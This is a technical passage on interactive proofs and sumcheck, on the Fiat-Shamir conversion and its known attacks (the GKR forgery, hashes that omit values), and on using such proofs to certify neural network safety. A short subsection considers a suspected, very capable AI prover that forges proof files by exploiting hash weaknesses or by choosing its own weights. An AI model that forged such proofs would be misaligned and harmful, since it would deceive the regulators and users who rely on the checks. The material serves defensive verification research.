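Reducing the degree of every open variable after each quantifier takes $n(n+3)/2$ rounds instead of $n$, and Katz puts the total error at $(3mn+n^2)/|F|$. For 100 variables and 400 clauses, this means 5,150 rounds and, with a 61-bit prime, an error of about $6\cdot10^{-14}$. The degree-reduction step comes from a simplified proof by Alexander Shen. Shamir kept the degrees low by first rewriting the formula into a "simple" form. SLMath's *IP for PSPACE* (2023) defines a formula as simple if at most one "for every" separates any occurrence of a variable from the quantifier that introduces it. Shamir reached this form by renaming variables before their degrees could double too many times.

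Interactive proofs cannot go beyond PSPACE, because a program using polynomial memory can calculate the best chance that any prover has of convincing a given verifier on a given input. The possible exchanges form a tree. Where the prover speaks, the value is the largest among the branches, and where the verifier speaks, it is the average over the verifier's random choices. The tree is exponentially large, but its depth is polynomial, so the program can work through it branch by branch in polynomial memory. Together with the converse, that every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof, this gives IP = PSPACE. The calculation also finds the prover's best message at every turn, so an honest prover needs only polynomial memory. However, it may need a lot of time. *Towards a Doubly Efficient IP = PSPACE* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) puts the running time of the original provers at $2^{\Omega(S\log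 S)}$ for a computation that uses memory $S$, which is more than exponential in $S$.

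## Can the conversation be replaced by a file that anyone can check later?

Regulators and customers usually want a document that they can keep and pass on to someone else to check. In an interactive proof, unlike a written one, the prover and verifier exchange messages, and the verifier uses random numbers and tolerates a small chance of error. A document can therefore replace the conversation only if the exchange of messages is not essential.

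### A verifier without randomness

A file can replace the conversation if the verifier uses no random numbers. Its questions then follow by a fixed rule from the claim and the prover's earlier answers, so a prover that knows the rule can work out the whole conversation in advance and write it down. Anyone can check the file later by running the verifier's program on the written answers. The file is short because a polynomial-time verifier can exchange only polynomially many symbols. A deterministic verifier always gives the same verdict on the same answers, so if its chance of accepting a false claim is below 1, that chance is 0.

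If the verifier is deterministic, the written conversation is a certificate, so the problem is in NP. If every true universal claim about ReLU networks had an interactive proof with such a verifier, NP would equal coNP.

Randomness without conversation probably adds little either. Here the prover hands over a fixed document, and the verifier then uses random numbers to check it. Under plausible conjectures about circuit size, the problems with such proofs are exactly those in NP.

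### Why the challenges must be unpredictable

In the earlier example, the formula ($x_1$ or $x_2$) and (not $x_1$) has the polynomial $h$. When the challenges are random modulo 101, the verifier accepts the false claim that $h$ sums to 0 with probability at most $4/101$.

Now suppose the prover knows that the first challenge will be 5, where the true first polynomial, $1-X^2$, has the value 77. The prover needs a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 0 and whose value at 5 is 77. Every multiple of $X^2-X$ is 0 at both 0 and 1, and $X^2-X$ is 20 at 5. The prover solves $20c\equiv 77$, finds $c=19$ and sends

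$$p_1(X)=19X^2-19X.$$

This passes the check, and $p_1(5)=380\equiv 77$, so the remaining claim is that $h(5,0)+h(5,1)=77$, which is true. The prover can now send the true second polynomial, $16X-20$, and will pass whatever the second challenge is. If that challenge is 7, both the polynomial and the verifier's own calculation of $h(5,7)$ give 92.

A forger who knows all the challenges needs very little computing power. For a formula with $n$ variables, the forger sends the zero polynomial in every round except the last, and then sends $c(2X-1)$, whose values at 0 and 1 sum to zero. The forger picks $c$ so that the value at $r_n$ equals $g(r_1,\dots,r_n)$, which anyone can compute from the formula. This works for every formula and all challenges, except in the rare case where $2r_n=1$ in the field. For 1,000 variables, the forger evaluates $g$ once, while an honest prover who computes its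 messages directly has to evaluate it on about $10^{301}$ assignments.

A transcript alone therefore convinces no third party. A later reader cannot tell whether the verifier drew 5 after receiving the polynomial or the prover built the polynomial around 5. The verifier's signature on the transcript helps only readers who trust the verifier. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* (2025) compares this to a professor who marks ten randomly chosen homework answers in front of an audience. The student may have bribed the professor to pick certain numbers, so each sceptic would have to question the student personally.

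### How few rounds are enough?

A protocol with very few rounds would be close to a document. In the simplest version, the verifier publishes a random string and the prover replies with a single message. László Babai and Shlomo Moran showed that this version is as powerful as any protocol with a fixed number of rounds.

Boppana, Håstad and Zachos proved in 1987 that if every problem in coNP had such a protocol, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level. NP and coNP, with one quantifier each, form the first level. Asking whether some smaller network agrees with a given one on every allowed input takes two quantifiers, so that question is on the second level. The collapse would mean that two quantifiers are enough to express every question in the hierarchy that uses more. Most theorists doubt this for much the same reason that they doubt NP = coNP.

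A counting argument shows that a short protocol would nearly produce certificates. *Polylogarithmic-round Interactive Proofs for coNP Collapse the Exponential Hierarchy* (Selman and Sengupta, 2004) uses a version of it. There are at most $2^n$ claims that are $n$ bits long. By repeating the two-message protocol, the parties can reduce the error on each claim to less than $2^{-2n}$. The chance that the verifier's random string fails for any claim is then below $2^{-n}$, so almost every string works for all of them. Someone could publish one such string for each claim length, and the prover's reply to it would serve as a certificate for anyone who has the string.

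This argument does not apply to sumcheck, because the handbook would have to print all $n$ challenges. The prover could then read the later challenges before sending its first polynomial and forge a proof as above.

Selman and Sengupta extend the barrier from a fixed number of rounds to any fixed power of $\log n$. If that many rounds were enough for coNP, the exponential hierarchy would collapse to its third level. This hierarchy is a counterpart of the polynomial hierarchy with exponential time limits. Sumcheck needs $n$ rounds, though the parties can reduce this somewhat by handling several variables at once. For the formula with 1,000 variables and degree 20, handling two variables per round halves the rounds to 500, but each message grows from 21 coefficients to 441. With ten variables per round, each message would contain about $1.7\cdot10^{13}$ coefficients.

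### Replacing the verifier with a hash function

In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed a way to remove the interaction altogether. It applies to public-coin protocols, in which the verifier sends only random numbers and keeps nothing secret. Sumcheck is one of these. In place of the verifier's random numbers, the method uses a hash function $H$, a fixed public program that turns any data into a short string with no apparent relation to the data. In sumcheck, the challenge for round $i$ becomes

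$$r_i=H(\text{formula},\,v_0,\,p_1,\dots,p_i).$$

The prover computes the challenges alone, by hashing, and writes its polynomials into a file. The checker recomputes each hash and then performs the verifier's usual checks. *Fiat-Shamir Transformation* (Orrù, 2026), a draft internet specification, sets out the exact format of such files and uses sumcheck as its example.

The forgery above is now harder, because the polynomial $19X^2-19X$ helps only if the challenge is 5, and its hash will probably give some other number. The prover can construct another polynomial that works for that number, but its hash will probably give a different challenge again.

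However, a prover preparing a file can discard failed lies in private and keep trying, whereas a live verifier rejects a failed lie. Modulo 101, a false first polynomial can agree with the true one at 2 of 101 points, so a prover needs about 50 attempts on average. Repeating the protocol no longer gives much protection. Ten live runs modulo 101 reduce the error to about $10^{-14}$, but a prover writing ten runs into a file can find a successful lie for each run in turn, with about 500 attempts in all.

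Files therefore need a large field. For the 1,000-variable formula with the 61-bit prime, a live verifier's error is near $10^{-14}$. A prime this small requires the version of sumcheck with the extra factor $e_x(r)$, which raises the degree in each variable from 20 to 21. A forger can wait to lie until the last round, where the true polynomial is easy to compute. A false polynomial can agree with the true one at up to 21 points, so each attempt succeeds with probability about $21/2^{61}$. The forger therefore needs about $10^{17}$ attempts, which would take a thousand processors about 30 hours if each tested a billion candidates a second. A 128-bit prime increases the time to about $5\cdot10^{17}$ years but only doubles the file size, from 170 to about 350 kilobytes.

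Formal analyses count attempts in a similar way. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (2026) uses a game in which a cheating prover may return the verifier to an earlier point and request a new challenge. The soundness bound depends on the number of rounds and the number of hashes the prover can compute. *VRMaaS* (2026), a proof system for the reward models that score a language model's answers during training, bounds the loss of soundness by $Q/2^{\kappa}$ for a prover who computes $Q$ hashes of $\kappa$ bits.

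Cryptographers call such a file an argument, because it is sound only against provers with limited computing power, while an interactive proof is sound against every prover. This is why short files for coNP claims can exist even if NP and coNP differ. A certificate system accepts no file for a false claim, but an argument system may accept many, and its users rely on nobody being able to find one.

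### What researchers have proved about sumcheck files

David Pointcheval and Jacques Stern published the first security proof for the method in 1996. They worked in the random oracle model, which treats the hash function as a truly random function that everyone can query but nobody can inspect. In *Finding a Nash Equilibrium Is No Easier Than Breaking Fiat-Shamir*, Choudhuri, Hubáček and colleagues (2019) prove that sumcheck keeps its soundness in this model. They point out that the method was originally applied to protocols with a fixed number of rounds, so its long record of practical use is weaker evidence about sumcheck.

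For a real hash function, they have a narrower result, which uses a family of hash functions by Ran Canetti and colleagues and covers formulas in which the number of variables grows only like a power of a logarithm. It also assumes that, for certain schemes for computing on encrypted data, even an attacker with considerably more than polynomial computing power can hardly do better than guess the key. For formulas with many variables and an ordinary hash function, soundness remains an assumption.

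The paper's title refers to a consequence of this assumption. Choudhuri and colleagues construct problems that reduce to finding a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in a two-player game where neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Anyone who could solve these problems quickly could either forge sumcheck files or count the satisfying assignments of formulas.

Researchers are still developing provably suitable hash functions. These must be correlation intractable, meaning that nobody can feasibly find an input whose hash stands in a specified relation to it. For sumcheck, the relation would hold when the input contains a false polynomial and the hash is a challenge that fails to expose it. In *Correlation Intractability for all Batched Relations*, Abram, Malavolta and Roy (2026) construct the first such hash functions whose complexity does not depend on that of the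 relation. Their guarantee covers relations that split into separate parts, as in a protocol repeated many times in parallel, and assumes that a lattice problem is hard.

### A failure in a standard protocol

A real hash function is a program, and a prover can do more with a program than query it. In the early 2000s, researchers used this to design protocols that are sound with a live verifier but unsound no matter which hash function replaces the verifier. Practitioners mostly ignored these results because nobody would have used the protocols except to demonstrate this failure.

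In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed that the same thing can happen to GKR, a standard protocol named after Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum. GKR checks a circuit's output layer by layer with sumchecks. For every hash function, they construct a circuit for which the method accepts a false statement. The circuit contains the hash function's program, so it can compute the challenges and set its internal values to pass the checks at those points. According to Quanta Magazine, the researchers can also embed this circuit in a useful program without changing the program's output.

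The attack does not affect GKR with a live verifier, because a circuit cannot compute random numbers that the verifier has not drawn yet. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) proves soundness for the live protocol and explicitly makes no claim about the hashed one. The attack also depends on a secret input from the prover, which a plain sumcheck for a fixed formula does not have. This is a reason to think a file made from a plain sumcheck is safer, but it does not prove that the file is sound.

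Polyhedra, a company that offers a system based on GKR, quickly adopted a change that the three researchers had suggested. The change requires the program under examination to be less complex than the hash function, so that the program cannot contain the hash function. Arnon and Yogev (2025), in *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation*, object that this is impractical in general, because engineers want simple hash functions and large circuits. In their alternative, the prover must solve a slow computational puzzle before it can derive a challenge. The prover puts the solution in the file, so the checker only has to confirm it, but a circuit would have to solve the puzzle itself to predict the challenge. They prove this secure in an idealised model and only for protocols with three messages, which excludes sumcheck because it has many rounds.

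In *How to prove more false statements*, Fenzi (2026) extends the attack to systems in which a program generates the statement to be proved, including variants of two well-known systems, Spartan and Aurora. He also proves that deriving the first challenge from the generated statement instead of the program fixes this weakness.

Experts disagree about the practical danger. Schneier on Security's *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* calls the 2025 result exciting in theory but highly contrived and unlikely to lead to real attacks. Canetti and Eylon Yogev, both quoted in Quanta Magazine, consider the attack serious, and Yogev believes thieves could use it to steal money. Justin Thaler, of Georgetown University and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, was more worried in the short term about programming mistakes.

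Events since then support Thaler's concern. In *Unfaithful claims*, Sheoran and Wik report the same kind of mistake in six proof systems, including Polyhedra's. Each system computed its challenges from a hash that omitted some values its later checks depended on. A cheating prover could therefore compute the challenges first and then solve for the omitted values. Sheoran and Wik show how to use this to "prove" a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem. Developers fixed all six systems between October 2025 and March 2026. Sheoran and Wik partly blame academic papers, which describe the live protocol and leave programmers to decide what to hash. For a claim about a neural network, the hash has to cover the weights and the specification as well as the prover's messages. *VRMaaS*, for example, includes a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights in the data it hashes before each challenge.

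### When the prover is a very capable AI

The meaning of "limited computing power" is less clear when a very capable AI system writes the file. Raw speed is the smaller concern, since each extra bit in the field and the hash roughly doubles the number of attempts a forger needs. But no field size protects against a prover that finds a weakness in the hash function or a mistake in the checking program. A prover that also designs or trains the network has a further advantage, because it can choose the weights, which are part of the claim, to suit the hash function. The GKR attack depends on this kind of freedom to choose what is being proved.

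Confidence in a hash function comes mainly from years of failed attempts to break it, most of them by people. The exponential time hypothesis had a similar record until AI found an algorithm that refuted it. The algorithm does not attack hash functions, but its discovery makes people's long failure to solve a problem weaker evidence that the problem is hard.

A live verifier needs none of these assumptions about hashing. The bound $nd/|F|$ holds however intelligent the prover is, provided that the verifier's program is correct and the prover cannot predict or influence the challenges. If the AI system itself is under suspicion, its users have good reason to keep the conversation and look for another way to let outsiders check it.

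The challenges can come from a randomness beacon, a service that publishes fresh random numbers on a fixed schedule. The US standards institute NIST, for example, has run one that issues 512 random bits every minute. In each round, the prover publishes its polynomial in a public record that nobody can backdate, and the beacon's next number becomes the challenge. With the 61-bit prime, each polynomial takes up only about 170 bytes, so the prover can publish it in full and nobody has to rely on a hash of it. At one round a minute, the 1,000 rounds take just under 17 hours. The polynomials, beacon values and publication times form a file that anyone can check years later, and the proof is sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power.

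Readers of this file have to trust the beacon and the record instead of the hash function. If the beacon's operator told the prover the next value in advance, the forgery with challenge 5 would be possible again. Several parties, such as a regulator, a customer and a competitor, can reduce this risk by each contributing a random number and adding the numbers modulo $p$. The sum is unpredictable if at least one party is honest and nobody can choose or withhold a number after seeing the others. A customer who contributes a number in every round then doesn't have to trust the other parties' numbers.

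A prover could also start many records at once and later show only the one that succeeded. With an error of $10^{-14}$ per record, a million records would give it a chance of at most $10^{-8}$ of getting a false claim accepted. A regulator can rule this out by having the developer register the network, the specification and a single record before the first challenge.

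## Which properties of neural networks does the theorem cover?

To use sumcheck on a neural network, the verifier needs a polynomial whose sum over all inputs is 0 exactly when the network has no violation. The verifier must also be able to evaluate this polynomial at any point without help. Shamir's protocol can handle properties that do not fit into a single sum, provided they are in PSPACE, and no protocol with one prover exists for properties outside PSPACE. Whether a claim is in PSPACE depends on the network's arithmetic and the specification language.

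### A network with two inputs

Consider a network with two input bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and two hidden units:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2).$$

The specification is that $h_1+h_2\le 1$. The first unit gives 1 when both bits are 1, the second gives 1 when $x_1=1$ and $x_2=0$, and otherwise they give 0. On bits, therefore, $h_1=x_1x_2$ and $h_2=x_1(1-x_2)$. The specification fails only if both units give 1, and "and" becomes multiplication, so the polynomial for a violation is

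$$g(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2\cdot x_1(1-x_2)=x_1^2x_2(1-x_2).$$

The prover claims that $g$ sums to 0 over the four inputs. Since $g(X,0)$ and $g(X,1)$ are both zero, its first message is the zero polynomial. If the challenge is 5, the prover then sends $g(5,X)=25X(1-X)$, whose values at 0 and 1 also sum to 0. If the next challenge is 7, this polynomial gives $-1050$, which is 61 modulo 101. The verifier evaluates the units' polynomials at $(5,7)$, multiplies the results, 35 and $-30$, and also gets 61.

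The verifier never runs the network during the protocol. It uses formulas that agree with the network on bits, and it can write these down only because it knows the weights. The point $(5,7)$ is not an input of the network, and running the network on it would give unit values of 11 and 0, while the formulas give 35 and $-30$. Black-box access to the network's outputs on real inputs would therefore not be enough for the final check.

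Since sumcheck works for any claimed total, it can also prove how many inputs violate a specification. An input violates the stricter specification $h_1+h_2\le 0$ if at least one unit gives 1. The rule for "or" turns this condition into $x_1-x_1^2x_2(1-x_2)$, which sums to 2 because the inputs $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ violate the specification. A prover can therefore prove the exact share of inputs that violate a specification for any network whose inputs have finitely many bits, given a large enough prime.

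### A variable for every wire

The two units above happen to have simple polynomials, but ReLU itself doesn't have one over a finite field. A finite field has no natural negative numbers, so one must first choose which half of it counts as negative. ReLU is then 0 on about half of the field, and a non-zero polynomial with that many roots has a degree of at least about $p/2$. For a 61-bit prime, this is more than $5\cdot10^{17}$.

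Representing numbers as bits avoids this problem. Computers usually store a signed number $z$ with a leading bit $s$ that is 1 if $z$ is negative. ReLU turns each remaining bit $z_i$ into $(1-s)z_i$, which is a polynomial of degree 2. Addition and multiplication can be built from "and", "or" and "not" gates, so the whole network is one large circuit.

Systems that prove a network ran correctly on one input face the same difficulty. *SafetyNets* (2017), for example, uses the GKR protocol to check a run by an untrusted server. *Towards Secure and Private AI* (2024) expresses a linear layer as a polynomial of degree 2, and lists splitting into bits and lookup tables as the two main techniques for functions like ReLU. In *Range-Arithmetic* (2025), the prover supplies a number $y$ for each value $a$ and proves that $y^2=a^2$ and that $y$ is not negative, so $y=|a|$ and ReLU is $(a+y)/2$. A universal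 claim covers every run, so any extra values like $y$ become further variables in the sum.

Depth causes another problem. Earlier, the degree of $g$ was at most the size of the formula because a formula uses each intermediate result only once, but a network passes each unit's output to many units in the next layer. An "and" gate adds the degrees of its two inputs, so the degree can double with every layer of gates. After 100 layers it may reach about $10^{30}$, so the verifier could not read even one message of the protocol.

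The remedy is to give every wire of the circuit its own variable. For an "and" gate with inputs $a$ and $b$ and output wire $w$, the polynomial

$$1-w-ab+2wab$$

is 1 if $w=ab$ and 0 otherwise, as long as all three are bits. Multiplying the checks for all gates by the wire that signals a violation gives a new polynomial. For each input, exactly one setting of the wires passes every check, so the sum still counts the violations. For the small network, with wires $w_1$ and $w_2$ for the two units, the polynomial is

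$$w_1w_2\,(1-w_1-x_1x_2+2w_1x_1x_2)\,(1-w_2-x_1(1-x_2)+2w_2x_1(1-x_2)).$$

The polynomial has degree 2 in each variable, but the sum now has 16 terms instead of 4. In a deeper network, the degree in a variable depends only on how many gates its wire connects to. If a wire connects to many gates, adding copies of it can keep this number small.

This requires many more variables. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020) tests its methods on a digit classifier with 784 inputs, 52,650 parameters and 6-bit arithmetic, so the input has 4,704 bits. If each multiply-add takes roughly 100 gates, the classifier's circuit has about 5 million wires, and sumcheck needs about 5 million rounds. If each wire touches at most three gates, the prover's messages total around 200 megabytes with a 61-bit prime, which a verifier can handle on a laptop.

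A network with real-valued inputs has infinitely many possible inputs, so the protocol cannot sum over them directly. For ReLU networks with fractional weights, it can instead sum over activation patterns, which use one bit per unit to record whether that unit is active. A linear program is enough to search a single pattern for a violation, as *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) recalls. Converting a polynomial-time algorithm for linear programs into a circuit then gives the polynomial, and the sum counts the patterns that contain a violation. This shows that a protocol exists, but it is hardly practical because the circuit would be far larger than the network.

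### Where the limit lies

The table uses two kinds of specification. A linear specification compares weighted sums of the inputs or outputs with fixed thresholds. A bit-vector specification can also refer to the individual bits of a number. NEXP, the exponential counterpart of NP, is the class of problems whose yes answers have proofs that may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. It contains PSPACE, and most theorists believe it is larger.

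| Network | Specification | Search for a violation | One-prover protocol for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, exact fractions | linear | NP-complete | yes |
| ReLU, weights stored in the number format | linear or bit-vector | NP-complete | yes |
| ReLU, exact weights, number format chosen separately | linear | NP-complete | yes |
| The same, with fixed-point numbers or a fixed exponent width | bit-vector | PSPACE-complete | yes |
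| The same, with any floating-point format | bit-vector | PSPACE-hard, in NEXP | unknown |
| Sigmoid, tanh and related functions, exact | linear | possibly undecidable | unknown |
| Smooth functions, with a safety margin | linear | NP-complete | yes, up to the margin |
| ReLU, repeated $T$ times, with size counted as $T$ copies | linear | NP-complete | yes |
| ReLU, repeated $T$ times, with only the digits of $T$ counted | linear | NEXP-complete | only if NEXP = PSPACE |
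| ReLU, repeated without limit | linear | undecidable | no |

Simplifying a network rarely makes claims about it easier to verify. The earlier translation from 3-SAT needed only one hidden layer and one output, with a box as the set of allowed inputs. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that such networks stay hard to verify for any set of allowed inputs that contains an open region. Narrow networks are also hard to verify. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) encodes a whole assignment as one base-4 input number, with the digit 1 for true and 3 for false. For example, the assignment true, false, true becomes $0.131$ in base 4, or $29/64$. The network extracts the digits one at a time and outputs 0 exactly when every clause is true.

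### Quantised networks

A quantised network calculates with numbers of few bits to save memory and energy. If its weights are stored in this format, a violation is short, because each number in the input uses no more bits than a weight. Alsmann and colleagues show that the search for a violation therefore stays in NP for both kinds of specification.

Developers often train a network with precise weights and choose the number format afterwards. The claim then consists of the precise network, the specification and the width of the format. A width of 1,000,000 bits takes only seven digits to specify, but an input with numbers that wide is no longer short. For linear specifications, Alsmann and colleagues still place the search in NP, because linear programs have short solutions. Their brief argument does not discuss how rounding affects this. For fixed-point numbers, a protocol exists whether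 or not their argument holds, because membership in PSPACE is enough.

Henzinger and colleagues proved in 2020 that the problem becomes PSPACE-hard with bit-vector specifications. They start from quantified formulas, which are complete for PSPACE, and store all the values of a variable in one very wide number. The earlier statement that for every $x$ there is a $y$ that differs from it has two cases, $x=0$ and $x=1$, so each number has two bits, one per case. One part of the network ignores its input and always outputs 01, the values of $x$ in the two cases. Another part passes on a two-bit input that contains a choice of $y$ for each case. The specification applies the formula ($x$ or $y$) and (not $x$ or not $y$) to both bit positions at once, and counts the result 11 as a violation. The input 10 produces 11, so the network has a violation, which means the statement is true.

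If the quantifiers are swapped, $y$ has to be the same in both cases, so the second part of the network may output only 00 or 11. The formula then gives 01 or 10. Neither is a violation, which matches the fact that no $y$ differs from both values of $x$.

A formula with $k$ "for every" variables needs numbers with $2^k$ bits. For $k=30$ this is 1,073,741,824 bits, but the claim only has to include this width, which takes ten digits. So a short claim can cover a billion cases.

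Alsmann and colleagues found a matching upper bound for fixed-point numbers. A program with polynomial memory cannot store a number with a billion bits, so it guesses the number one bit at a time, starting with the lowest. It stores the position, the carries, the rounding so far and a guess about which units are active. This is enough because each bit of a fixed-point sum depends only on the bits in the same position and a carry.

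A floating-point number has an exponent that sets the position of its point, so a computer must line up two numbers before adding them. The program then has to remember every bit inside the shift. In the usual 32-bit format, the exponent has 8 bits, so the shift is at most about 250 places. If the width of the exponent may grow with the claim, the shift can become exponentially long, and the method needs too much memory. The best known upper bound for this case is NEXP. It is not known whether the problem is still in PSPACE, and therefore whether its safety claims have a protocol with one prover.

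Henzinger and colleagues take their result as evidence that quantised networks are harder to verify than idealised ones. Alsmann and colleagues instead attribute the extra hardness to the richer specification language. But their own results suggest a combination of causes, because bit-vector specifications alone don't take the problem out of NP. The hardness proof also needs numbers exponentially longer than the claim that describes them, and no chip uses such numbers. For an ordinary network with 8-bit or 32-bit arithmetic, a violation is short and plain sumcheck is enough.

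### Smooth functions

Sigmoid and tanh, two smooth alternatives to ReLU, use the exponential function. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) studies exact verification for networks that may use ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and the function $\tau(t)=\ln(1+\mathrm{ReLU}(t))$. It proves that an algorithm for this problem exists exactly when one exists for deciding all statements about real numbers with addition, multiplication and exponentiation. Alfred Tarski's question of whether the second algorithm exists has been open since the 1950s. Bollig's lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (April 2026) still list the answer as unknown.

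The link comes from an identity for numbers $r$ between 0 and 1, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function:

$$\ln r=\sigma^{-1}(r)-2\tanh^{-1}(r)+\tau(r).$$

A specification can invert a function by asking for the input that produces a given output. These networks can therefore express logarithms. Inverting a logarithm gives an exponential, and together the two turn sums into products.

The difficulty disappears if the answer may be wrong within a small margin of the safety threshold, a version of the problem that Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) study in *Iterated Narrow Networks*. Suppose an output of 0.8 or more is bad and the margin $\delta$ is 0.01. The verifier must detect a violation if some allowed input gives at least 0.79, and must accept the network if every allowed input gives less than 0.78. Otherwise, either answer is acceptable. The paper shows that this problem is NP-complete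 for networks with sigmoid, tanh, GELU and most other common activation functions, even if no layer has more than six units. An interactive proof can therefore establish safety for every such network whose outputs all stay below 0.78. Tarski's question also doesn't arise for the deployed version of a smooth network, because a computer calculates tanh with a finite program on finitely many bits.

### Networks that run again and again

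A controller applies the same network $N$ repeatedly, so each state follows from the last by $x_{k+1}=N(x_k)$. The claim that the system never reaches a bad state within $T$ steps is a claim about $T$ copies of $N$ in a row. At 50 decisions a second, an hour of operation requires 180,000 copies. The combined network is large, but the claim is still in coNP, and sumcheck covers it.

If the claim gives $T$ only as a number, ten digits are enough to specify billions of steps. Bournez and colleagues prove that deciding whether a violation exists is then NEXP-complete, even for networks with layers of four units. Without a limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable. Their networks can imitate any computer program by storing the program's memory in the digits of the state. Similarly, Bollig shows that no algorithm can always decide whether a recurrent network, which reads a sequence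 one item at a time, accepts at least one sequence.

A protocol with one prover cannot cover the undecidable case, and it can cover the NEXP-complete case only if NEXP equals PSPACE. Adding more provers does not solve the problem either. László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund proved that two provers who cannot communicate can establish any yes answer to a problem in NEXP, so the provers could prove that a violation exists. The provers could prove that no violation exists only if NEXP were equal to coNEXP, the class of NEXP problems with their yes and no answers swapped.

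Developers can sometimes replace a claim about unlimited time with a claim about a single step. They look for an invariant, a region $R$ that contains every starting state and no bad state, such that $N(x)$ is in $R$ whenever $x$ is. The state then stays in $R$ forever. If linear inequalities describe $R$, this is an ordinary universal claim about one application of the network. However, some safe networks have no invariant that linear inequalities can describe. Otherwise an algorithm could settle every case, which is impossible, by searching for such an invariant and a violation at the same time.

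Bournez and colleagues' construction repeatedly magnifies parts of the state fourfold. They believe, but have not proved, that networks that never magnify differences between states are easier to verify over long periods.

Input length matters in a similar way for transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. According to *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024), whether a transformer encoder accepts any input at all is undecidable in general, but is in NEXP for a broad class with fixed-width arithmetic. A deployed model has a limit on its input length. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and it accepts up to 100,000 of them, there are about $10^{500{,}000}$ possible prompts, but each takes only about 1.7 million bits, so a formal claim about all of them is in coNP. If the model picks its words at random, the random bits can count as part of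 the input.

The theorem shows only that a protocol exists. For comparison, *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) notes that ordinary verification tools still had trouble with networks of more than a few million neurons.

### The network on paper and the program that runs

Most verification tools prove claims about a network that calculates with exact real numbers, while the deployed program rounds after almost every operation. In the common 64-bit format, $2^{53}+1-2^{53}$ gives 0, because $2^{53}+1$ has too many digits and is rounded to $2^{53}$. The same sum gives 1 when ordered as $2^{53}-2^{53}+1$. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) used such effects to build networks that change their behaviour when the hardware adds in a certain order or with a certain precision. None of the verifiers they tested detected this.

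Sumcheck adds no rounding errors, since finite-field arithmetic is exact. But it proves a claim about the circuit the verifier writes down. If that circuit leaves out the deployed program's rounding, the program may violate its specification even though the proof is valid.

The circuit should therefore reproduce the program bit for bit. Parallel hardware makes this harder because the order of additions can change between runs. The specification then has to hold for every input and every order the hardware might use. Since an order also has a short description, a violation can still be described briefly and the claim remains in coNP. However, the circuit grows, and someone has to know exactly which orders are possible. Szász and colleagues expect verification of deployed networks to need much more computation than verification of idealised ones.

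The order of addition doesn't affect the result in integer arithmetic, as long as no sum exceeds the available range. Conventional tools can already verify small integer networks exactly. For the 6-bit digit classifier, Henzinger and colleagues' program settled all 99 robustness claims in which each pixel could change by one level, and 54 of the 97 in which each could change by four. The better of the two older set-ups they compared it with settled 92 of the first group and 1 of the second.

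### What a formal specification can express

A specification may compare several runs of a network. For example, a fairness specification may require a credit model to make the same decision about two applicants who differ only in a protected characteristic. The circuit then contains two copies of the network, and a violation is a pair of applicants. Some specifications mix "for every" and "there is", such as the requirement that a controller has at least one safe action in every state. Shamir's protocol also covers these specifications when the states and actions have a fixed number of bits.

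Other properties are hard to formalise. Bollig's example is an image classifier that should recognise dogs. Verifying that it always does would require a mathematical definition of which images show a dog, and anyone who had such a definition would probably not need the network. Local robustness avoids the need for this definition, but it does not cover dogs that look different from the one in the labelled picture.

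A developer could use a second network as the specification, such as a classifier that marks harmful answers. The two networks together form one circuit, so the theorem applies. The prover then establishes that the classifier never marks any of the first network's answers as harmful, but this doesn't rule out harmful answers that the classifier misses.

A person's judgement cannot replace the classifier in the protocol, because the verifier's last step is to evaluate the specification at a point such as $(5,7)$, where there is no answer for a person to judge.

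## How much work must the prover do?

Sumcheck keeps the verifier's work small by leaving almost everything to the prover. In round $i$ the textbook prover sums $g$ over every assignment to the $n-i$ variables that are still open, and it needs $d+1$ such sums to fix a polynomial of degree $d$. Over all rounds this takes

$$(d+1)(2^{n-1}+2^{n-2}+\dots+1)=(d+1)(2^n-1)$$

evaluations of $g$.

Czerner and colleagues generously assume a prover that checks ten million assignments a second. In 20 minutes it checks a little over $2^{33}$ assignments, enough for 33 variables. Each further variable doubles the time, so 63 variables would take about 29,000 years. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels with 8 bits per pixel already has 6,272 input bits, and the network's wires add more variables.

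The textbook prover is no faster on easy claims. If a formula with 1,000 variables contains the clauses "$x$" and "not $x$", one resolution step shows that it is unsatisfiable, but this prover still works through about $10^{301}$ assignments.

### Why no prover is fast on every claim

A better protocol can help with easy claims, but probably not with all claims. Suppose unsatisfiability had an interactive proof whose honest prover runs in polynomial time. Anyone could then test a formula in polynomial time by running the prover and verifier on one computer. If the formula is unsatisfiable, completeness guarantees that the verifier accepts. If it is satisfiable, the verifier almost certainly rejects, because soundness holds against every prover, including the honest prover's program when it is run on a false claim. If the prover's program exceeds its time limit, the user stops it and rejects.

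The two programs together would decide unsatisfiability in randomised polynomial time, and swapping the answers would decide satisfiability. Every problem in NP would then be in BPP, the class of problems that randomised polynomial-time programs solve with a small chance of error. Most theorists consider this about as unlikely as P = NP. The argument applies to any coNP-complete problem, including deciding whether a ReLU network has no violation. It rules out only a prover that is fast on every input. A prover could still be fast on many claims of practical interest, as SAT solvers are.

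### Deciding and counting

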